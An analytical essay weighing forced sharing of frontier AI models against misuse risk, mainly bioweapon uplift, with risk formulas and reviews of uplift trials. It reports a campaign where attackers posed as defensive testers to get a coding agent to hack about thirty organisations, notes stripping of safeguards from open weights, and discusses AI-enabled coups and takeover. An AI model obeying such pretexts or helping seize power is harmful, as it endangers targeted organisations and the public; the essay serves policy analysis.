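# Forced AI diffusion and the proliferation of dangerous capabilities

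## What forced diffusion is and why it carries a misuse risk

Forced diffusion is a legal duty on a leading AI developer, or on an owner of the computing power that AI needs, to share models, access or resources with others. A diffusion remedy is a particular measure of this kind, such as an order to publish a model. An incumbent is a developer or compute owner that already holds a leading position. Forced diffusion aims at contestability, meaning how far rivals can realistically challenge an incumbent. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the goal as a market that firms can enter and leave fairly easily and in which no single firm has outsized power over the others.

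A model useful enough to be worth sharing may also be useful for doing harm. Sharing it can cause proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people who could not use it before. Proliferation raises the misuse risk, which is the expected harm from people who deliberately use a capability to do damage.

### How a small lead could become permanent

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964, in a passage quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The worry behind forced diffusion is that one AI developer could leave the others behind in a similar way. A developer whose AI does research well can work faster than its rivals and build a better AI, which speeds up its research further. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this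 an intelligence feedback loop and warn that it could let the leading lab keep extending its lead, if new advances do not become too hard to find. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that goes further, holding that once AI does most AI research, any gap can only widen, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

Parts of the loop already exist. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI did 1% of its research and development work on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in a survey of the evidence; its co-authors include staff of Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Better AI adds research labour,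 but each further advance takes more labour to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel out, and above 1 progress accelerates. The survey cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

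Possible obstacles include the computing power that experiments need, large training runs that can take three months or more, and tasks that may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they lack direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs.

Acceleration alone also does not make a lead permanent. Suppose two developers follow the same curve, one six months behind the other. The follower reaches every milestone six months late however fast progress becomes, but those six months cover more progress as the pace rises. At ten times today's pace, they would cover about five years of progress at the current rate. A lead that large may let the leader lock up scarce chips or customers. For the gap in months to grow as well, the leader needs something the follower lacks, such as more computing power or better research tools that it keeps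 in-house. Forced diffusion would reduce this kind of advantage. Korinek and Vipra propose countering the loop by sharing research results and giving outsiders swift access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools.

Sceptics answer that AI spreads too quickly for any of this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that nations' early advantages do not last, mainly because efficiency gains let followers do more with fewer resources. The usual measure of this spread is the capability lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Chan and colleagues, who grant that diffusion could help to preserve checks on power, cite a May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag.

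A lead of only four months is good evidence that leads have not been permanent so far. But the estimate comes from a period when people still did much of the research, and it covers only models that outsiders can use, while developers use their newest systems internally first.

### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A leader might also pull away for reasons unrelated to automated research. Korinek and Vipra note that training a large model is a big fixed expense, citing an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting the model to a new use costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. The average cost therefore falls as customers multiply (economies of scale), and one model can serve many industries (economies of scope). Spending on computing for frontier systems had also grown about 3.1-fold a year. As competing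 at the frontier becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra feared that AI would follow the online platforms, where years of fierce, loss-making competition left only one or two firms. They were not certain, because the market might grow as fast as the costs, and they counted 14 companies whose models had already overtaken the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

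In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say they think the fear that AI is a natural monopoly is misplaced. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. They argue that a fixed cost shuts out rivals only if it is large relative to the market. By their rough figures, OpenAI has $1 billion in training costs, $5 billion in running costs, and more than $10 billion in revenue.

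They also argue that catching up is cheap. Performance follows a power law in training compute, so each further gain in quality costs far more than the last, and a follower can save money by stopping just short of the leader. The cost of training to a given standard halves about every eight months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, against more than $100 million for the weaker GPT-4. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but point out that anyone can now repeat the run. They also see little danger from user data, because progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and well-built practice environments matter more than a large user base. If market power did appear, they would advise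 doing nothing for now, since a period of high profits rewards innovation.

The two accounts are more compatible than they look. A cost that halves every eight months falls about 2.8-fold a year, while Korinek and Vipra put the growth in the cost of the frontier at about 3.1-fold a year. Matching last year's leader therefore keeps getting cheaper even as matching the current leader gets more expensive. Last year's capabilities are enough for a business that wants its documents summarised, but they may not be enough for a developer whose AI builds the next AI. Goldstein and Salib rebut feedback loops that run through training costs and user data, but their argument does not rule out one that runs through research. They also set aside chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. Their case is strong for the current market in models but much weaker as a forecast for a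 time when AI does the research.

Diffusion has a real economic downside. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample. In the paper's economic model, a narrower gap benefits software developers who use AI but makes incumbents' AI models lose value faster. A law that speeds up diffusion therefore reduces the reward for building the next model.

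### The four remedies

Mandatory weight release would require a developer to publish a trained model's weights, which it could not then recall. The developer would still keep much else, including tools, serving capacity and contractual assurance, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists among the things that do not travel with the weights. Some advocates favour a mild form of mandatory release. *Position* (2025), for example, calls for a rule that frontier labs release small "analog" models that deliberately lack the full model's performance. A bill in Congress would compel developers to hand over full weights on request, but only to a federal evaluation programme, not to rivals or the public, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

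Mandatory API access would leave the weights with the provider. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model over a network and receive only its answers. Scholars have argued for this too, and Korinek and Vipra see a case for non-discrimination rules like those that bind public utilities. Rivals could use the answers for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Providers know this. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski recounts how Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed it after criticism.

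Under structured access, the provider vets and monitors users, and how much access they get depends on who they are and what they will use the model for. The provider keeps the weights and decides whom to admit, unless the law removes that choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) proposes this remedy. It is a discussion draft from June of that year, which FedScoop explains is a bill not yet formally introduced. It would require AI firms to give developers of critical open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the arrangement as "controlled access to select frontier models". This particular duty would improve security but hardly increase contestability, because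 the beneficiaries maintain software and do not compete with AI developers.

Compute sharing gives others access to AI chips and data centres instead of a finished model. The leader keeps its model weights, and recipients must supply their own data and skill. According to FedScoop, the same House draft would write into law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that supplies data, training and resources for AI development. Konwinski argues for a larger research commons with frontier-scale computing. Both would rely on public money or willing donors. Requiring private owners to give up capacity would go further than either proposal.

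Governments have also used the law to stop models from spreading. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The well-documented cases of companies being ordered to share technology come from older industries.

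### Why a model is harder to share than a patent

In the best-known case, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) settled a federal antitrust suit in 1956 by agreeing to license more than 7,800 patents without royalties. Corrigan cites research that found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, and the settlement is partly credited for the American semiconductor industry. Electricity and telephone networks faced different duties. Korinek and Vipra point to the US ban on undue preference in the supply of power, and to European rules that let national regulators impose access requirements on communications networks.

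Those duties cost the owner revenue and may have made it less willing to invest, but they put the public in little danger. A second firm making transistors, or a second telephone company using the same wires, gave few people a new way to kill or sabotage. Patents also cover individual inventions, so a court worried about a particular one could have excluded it.

The understanding of code that lets a general-purpose model repair a program also lets it find ways to break into one, so anyone who gets the model gets both abilities. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used an ordinary commercial coding agent rather than a model built for hacking. They told it that it was doing defensive security testing, and it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

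Developers try to block the dangerous skills with trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. These safeguards failed to prevent the espionage campaign, but Anthropic could detect it because the model ran as Anthropic's service. A developer can't detect misuse this way when people run published weights themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power, though it credits open models with real benefits for competition and science. The choice of remedy therefore determines how much of the danger spreads with the useful capabilities.

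How much harm follows also depends on uplift, which is how much access to the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, and on what that person could have used anyway. Marginal risk is the misuse risk that a remedy adds beyond what existing models, tools and knowledge already allow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the bill's term for a large general-purpose model). So if a freely downloadable model already gives out a dangerous recipe, a second model that does the same would still count under the bill, even though it adds little marginal risk.

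An obvious fix is to add a safety exemption to the sharing duty, so that a firm can withhold anything that would be dangerous to share. But the firm that claims the exemption may also profit from withholding.

### Concentrated control or widespread access

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about which danger is worse. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and does not favor openness at all costs. But Konwinski objects to letting a few companies decide who may work at the frontier and on what, however thoughtful their leaders are. On this view, safety comes from error correction, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that requires many capable people with access to frontier systems. Chan and colleagues raise a graver concern about concentration. They argue that states, companies and branches of government can keep one another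 in check only while no actor can vastly out-think the rest.

The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes the opposite position. It supposes that advanced AI will make some very destructive weapon both cheap to build and nearly impossible to defend against. Defense is hard because an attacker can choose any avenue, or release two pandemics at once, and defenders must cover every possibility. Training costs keep falling, so the longer capabilities spread, the more intrusive and less effective any later control becomes. The essay concludes that a central authority must develop such capabilities first and keep them from everyone else. It expects that authority to be the American and Chinese governments, and argues that most people would probably live well under it, because in a very rich world even slightly altruistic rulers could afford to be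 generous.

In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter disputes that last step, arguing that rulers also have an urge to dominate. The commenter says firearms made ordinary people politically relevant because a peasant could now shoot a knight, and welcomes cheap offensive weapons for that reason. The analogy is weak here because a pandemic can't be aimed at a particular person the way a gun can. But the essay's reassurance is also weak, because it depends on the kindness of a few people whom nobody could remove.

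Each camp believes that the other's mistake would be the irreversible one, so the argument tends to become a comparison of coup risk and proliferation risk. Korinek and Vipra, who favour more sharing, concede that competition will have to give way if AI comes to pose serious safety risks. They do not say who would decide when that point has been reached.

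## How to weigh contestability gained against misuse risk added

A regulator deciding when safety should outweigh competition needs to estimate how much harm each diffusion remedy would add and how much it would help rivals challenge the incumbent. Neither estimate will be precise, but splitting each into parts shows which facts matter most and where people disagree.

### The parts of added misuse risk

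For one kind of harm, such as engineered epidemics, the misuse risk that a remedy adds is roughly the product of five quantities:

added harm = *N* × *p* × *u* × *D* × *T*

*N* is the number of people who become able to use the capability without safeguards. *p* is the chance that one of them attempts harm in a given year. *u* is the increase in each attempt's chance of success. *D* is the damage from a successful attempt. *T* is how many years earlier the capability spreads because of the remedy. The total for a remedy is the sum over every kind of harm, in the same unit as *D*, such as deaths.

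Because the quantities are multiplied, one very small quantity can keep the product small even when the others are large. For biological attacks, *p* has so far been the very small one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

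Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, has already made a calculation of this kind for one narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. The calculation multiplies six factors: the number of people at each level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. If AI could coach an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree through the laboratory work and also help them plan, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

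The number of capable people rose elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rose only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people had less training, and Righetti judged such people less likely to try. So *N* and *p* need separate values for each group. The effects of ability and willingness also compound. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the degree-holders' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their rate of attempts was raised, to one per million people. Raising both gave more than 100,000.

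All these figures are very uncertain. The estimate of 14,000 deaths has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 8,000 deaths. But they had read Righetti's estimates first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

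Both *N* and *u* depend on what people could already do without the remedy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a way to measure the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or earlier technology such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much of the harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the harm, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete.

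They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model (train it further on their own examples) to depict a particular person, and many such models could run on a phone.

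The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 puts that assumption in doubt. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly, and published weights stay in circulation after it does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm could follow.

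A legal duty to share should be compared with the world without that duty, where people can still use closed models over the network and some will get past the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. If an attacker can already get past the hosted model's safeguards, *u* is only the additional help from having the weights.

However, a moving baseline can hide how much risk has built up. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers' safety policies for comparing each new model with earlier AI systems instead of with what people could do without AI, since this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before. No single increase would look alarming, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6. A regulator deciding on one remedy needs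 to know how much risk it would add, but someone also has to track the total.

### How soon the capability would have spread anyway

When open-weight models trail the frontier closely, *T* shrinks the estimate more than any other factor. A duty to publish a model today adds only the harm that occurs before a comparable open model would have arrived. With the four-month lag that Chan and colleagues cite, *T* is about a third of a year. If open models trailed by five years, the estimate for the same release would be fifteen times as large.

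The capability gap between open-weight and closed models can be small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model from August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. An order to publish the closed model that month would have added little to the abilities this test measures that were already available to the public.

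But the average lag may be a poor guide to *T* for the most dangerous capabilities. Developers might stop publishing weights once models pass some level of danger, or governments might order them to stop. The spread that "would have come anyway" could then be years away. A standing duty to share would also bring forward the spread of each later capability, and each would add its own term to the sum.

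*T* also differs from person to person. A state agency that is refused a model may steal it, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains hospital software probably can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple model of this, in which each group that lacks access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the fraction of the AI model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for that group at that date.

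Commey's starting rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After two years, release would add about 15% of the model's usefulness for these attackers and 25% for defenders. Opportunistic attackers with no other route would gain almost all of it. The rates are assumptions, not measurements, but it is plausible that withholding a model hinders amateurs most and the best-equipped adversaries least.

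### A worked example

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year if they could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The comparison was with a world where only closed models had this ability and good safeguards prevented such help. Greenblatt reasoned that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that the open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%.

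The arithmetic needs a correction or an extra assumption. An added 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths works out to 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, either the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, which is more than "somewhat" above 0.1%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt says that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the average, and that one attack might inspire others. These factors could explain the difference, but Greenblatt gives no calculation to show that they do. The estimate is best read as a range that starts at about 30,000.

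Some invented inputs show how the formula could produce the higher figure. Suppose that 10 million people gain the capability, that one in 30 million of them attempts an attack each year, and that the model raises an attempt's chance of causing a pandemic by one percentage point. That would mean one attempt every three years on average and a 0.33% yearly chance of an extra pandemic. If each pandemic killed 30 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year. With a tenth as many would-be attackers, it would be 10,000, and nobody can measure such a rare intention to within a factor of ten.

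The result is a yearly rate of harm from having such models in circulation. The harm from a particular legal duty depends on how much sooner it makes the models arrive. A duty that brought them forward by six months would add about 50,000 expected deaths in total at the higher rate and 15,000 at the lower one. The table also includes the increase of 12,000 deaths a year in Righetti's scenario, which assumes no safeguards and covers only lone attackers and very small groups.

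| Added deaths per year of availability | Four months earlier | Six months earlier | Five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 33,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 30,000 (30 million × 0.1%) | 10,000 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 12,000 (Righetti's increase) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |

These totals assume a constant rate from the first day. Attackers would need time to learn and prepare, so the first months may be less dangerous than later ones. But the estimate leaves out attacks by states and large organisations.

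Greenblatt also valued the deaths at $1 million to $10 million each, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a service, which Greenblatt doubted they would. A six-month advance would cost $50 billion to $500 billion in total, and the benefits of earlier access would also last only six months.

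Even so, Greenblatt advised people who worry most about AI escaping human control not to campaign against such releases. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths from pandemics. Open weights would help because outside researchers could study and retrain the models freely and the public would see what AI can do. Fighting the popular supporters of open models would also be politically damaging. Greenblatt would not campaign for release either, because it would probably lead to many deaths for an uncertain benefit. Greenblatt also expected to oppose open weights once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

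The argument depends on how much safety research needs the largest open models. One commenter replied that researchers had barely used the full-sized DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that this was quite uncertain, and had already conceded that open weights would matter much less if AI companies gave safety researchers better access. This is a reason to prefer structured access, which could provide much of the research benefit without giving amateurs the weights.

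### Five tests of contestability

Contestability has no natural unit, unlike misuse harm, which can be counted in deaths. A rough way to score contestability is to answer yes, partly or no to five questions about a rival that relies on the remedy: can it build a competing product, modify the model, train a successor, set its own price, and survive being cut off?

Some licences forbid using a model to compete with its developer, which can stop a rival from building a competing product even with full technical access. Kapoor and colleagues note that some closed developers let customers fine-tune their models, but that this is more restrictive and costly than fine-tuning open weights. A rival that pays the incumbent for each request can't freely set its own price, since the incumbent can raise that charge or undercut the rival's product. Hosted access can also end abruptly, as it did for users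 of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, and developers regularly retire old models.

Whether a lead becomes permanent depends most directly on whether competitors can train a successor model. A company that can only resell the incumbent's current model will fall behind when the next one appears. Access to the current model's weights gives the company a starting point for training its own, but it still needs data, expertise and computing power. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among the businesses that build on them, but not among the suppliers of chips and computing.

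The 1956 AT&T decree is useful evidence here because it worked in some markets but failed in the one it was meant to open. It required AT&T's telephone group, the Bell System, to open its patents and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that these patents were 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. About 58% of them had their main use outside telecommunications, partly because of Bell's war work and basic research.

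The economists measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. These citations rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. They estimated that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Patent citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, but *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), the peer-reviewed version of the study, compares Bell's patents with closely matched ones from other companies and also finds a lasting increase.

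Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications. Bell owned both the factory that made telephone equipment and the local telephone companies that bought it, and those companies refused to connect any telephone Bell had not made. A rival that used the patents to design a better telephone would therefore have had almost no one to sell it to.

Outside telecommunications, the patents would have passed all five tests, with "invention" in place of "model". Companies could build on the technology, improve it and set their own prices, and Bell was not in their markets to compete with them or cut them off. Inside telecommunications, companies could modify the inventions freely, but they needed Bell's network to sell a competing product. This is a warning for forced diffusion, which is meant to help companies that compete with the incumbent. A developer that also controls the cloud service,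 the office software and the customers could publish its weights and lose little of its position. Sharing would then help more in industries the developer has not entered, which is a real economic gain but doesn't prevent a permanent lead in AI.

### Problems with dividing one by the other

Dividing a remedy's contestability score by the harm it adds gives a crude measure of value, but it can produce silly rankings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remedy A passes one contestability test and adds 10 expected deaths, while remedy B passes four and adds 1,000. A's ratio is 25 times better, yet A leaves the incumbent almost unchallenged. It makes more sense to ask whether passing three more tests is worth 990 more expected deaths. That is a political judgement, but framing it this way makes the trade-off explicit.

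An expected death toll also leaves out how large and how unlikely the disaster is. On Greenblatt's higher figure, a six-month advance means roughly a one-in-600 chance of an extra pandemic that kills 30 million people, and otherwise probably no extra pandemic. That averages to 50,000 deaths, but a society might reasonably give up more to avoid this risk than to avoid 50,000 deaths spread across ordinary accidents, because a pandemic that large could also disable the institutions that have to respond.

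The average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the historical estimates that Righetti reviewed put the average large epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Righetti's central inputs, a 0.15% chance and 2.5 million deaths, multiply to 3,750 deaths a year. His published baseline of 2,000 is lower because it appears to be the median of many simulations, and the median is well below the mean when a few outcomes are extreme.

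One response is to choose the remedy that does tolerably well under many assumptions instead of the one that does best on average. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such a method, robust decision making, which analysts use widely for climate and disaster risks, but adds that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. A simpler check is to move each input to either end of its plausible range and see whether the ranking of the remedies changes.

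The comparison also depends on whether access can be reversed. Suppose, again for illustration, that a shared model is ten times as dangerous as Greenblatt estimated, and testers discover this after three months. If rivals had only API access, the government could suspend it and the expected toll would stop at about 250,000, but nobody can recall published weights. If the discovery also persuaded other developers to withhold similar models, *T* would grow from months to years, because similar capabilities would no longer have spread soon anyway. Commey accounts for irreversibility by adding a separate one-time penalty for steps that nobody can undo. Closed access can carry such a penalty too, for instance if a political faction captures the provider.

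### When too few people have access

In the formula, misuse risk can only rise as more people gain access, because *N* counts potential attackers but not the defenders who could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. In Commey's model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. That advantage alone does not justify release, since opportunistic attackers may do more damage than the extra defenders prevent. Commey compares four policies, each of which is best for some set of inputs: controlled access, early access for defenders before a public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

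More seriously, the people who already have access may be dangerous themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, compares coup risk with proliferation risk in a chart, according to who can use a dangerous capability. It rates coup risk as very high when only one actor has access. Coups have normally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A leader with exclusive use of AI that surpasses the best human experts might instead hack automated weapons, or design and build new ones in secret, and nobody else would have comparable AI to stop them. Denying everyone access is safe only if the guardrails hold, because a person who got around them would be the only one with the capability.

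Total risk may therefore fall as access widens from one actor to several, then rise as it reaches the general public. The level of access that minimizes risk depends on the capability. Forethought recommends sharing skill in strategy and planning widely, giving hacking capabilities first to those who secure critical systems, and keeping military research from the public while letting several government bodies monitor it. The evidence consists of scenarios about systems far more capable than those of 2025, with no estimated probabilities, so nobody can simply subtract coup risk from the deaths in the table above.

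Exclusive access is already a practical question, though. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an online essay, objects that a few private actors now decide who may prepare against threats that could rival those from states. Wider access would answer that objection, but it need not include competitors. Forethought most wants to include outsiders such as auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from different parties. They could help to stop a coup without selling a rival product, so sharing with them could greatly reduce coup risk and still earn no points on the five tests.

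## What spreading AI adds to the risk of biological weapons

Help with biological weapons could cause more deaths than almost any other capability that forced diffusion might spread. Researchers have tried many times to measure how much AI helps, but their results differ. AI makes beginners several times better at written tasks, but it made little measurable difference in the largest laboratory trial. A regulator estimating how much a diffusion remedy would add to the risk has to decide which result is more relevant to a real attacker.

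### Where a model can help and where it can't

A language model can help a would-be attacker in roughly the ways it helps a biology student. It can explain research the person couldn't otherwise follow, break a project into steps, and suggest why an experiment failed. Help with failed experiments may matter most to someone working in secret, who can't ask a colleague.

An AI model can't supply materials or equipment, and it can only describe hands-on skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or recognising that they look unhealthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks. It also distinguishes lone attackers, who gain information but still lack practical skill, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment and so get further with the same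 information. Insiders can bypass many of the usual checks. States gain least in relative terms because they already employ specialists, though even a modest improvement to a large programme could matter a great deal.

Physical obstacles also make uplift figures easy to misread. Suppose a project has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and AI raises three of them to 90%. The chance of finishing rises from about 6% to 36%. If the fourth stage is instead a physical one with a 1% chance of success, AI still multiplies the overall chance nearly sixfold, but only from 0.13% to 0.73%. A "fourfold uplift" therefore indicates little about the overall chance of success until someone measures the hardest step that AI leaves unchanged.

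That step may change. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares describe three laboratory experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. Such robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill for people who can get access to them.

### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the correct ones. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialties. The leading model of the time scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model with its biology filters switched off.

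The experts' low score partly reflects strict marking, and doesn't mean they get most of their own work wrong. The test shows that models have troubleshooting knowledge that people usually acquire through years of practice, but it can't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the advice.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) looked at the first of these gaps. The researchers gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of on-screen tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so participants weren't getting all the help available. Almost 90% reported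 little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar for planning. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people using only the internet. If one person in ten succeeded without AI, about one in three would succeed with it. AISI tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring, but the non-experts only had to write the protocols, not carry them out.

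Earlier studies found a much smaller effect. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares cite an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage. They also cite an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Better models probably explain part of the change since then, but the studies' tasks differ too much to establish a trend.

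### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest test of whether this help carries over to a laboratory. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. In the summer of 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. All of them could use the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters.

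Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the other group, and got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

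The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The researchers had planned for 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their pooled estimate for the core tasks is a 1.32-fold increase, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%. At the top of the estimated range, the rate would rise by nearly nine percentage points to 15.5%. Even that is less than the extra 10% in the scenario that Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had modelled earlier. The scenario therefore looks pessimistic for the models of mid-2025, though the trial doesn't show whether the same is true for later ones.

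Unlike these volunteers, a determined attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. But the attacker could take longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with training and use a newer model. The 2025 models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that later models may not make. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

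### Why Anthropic didn't wait for proof

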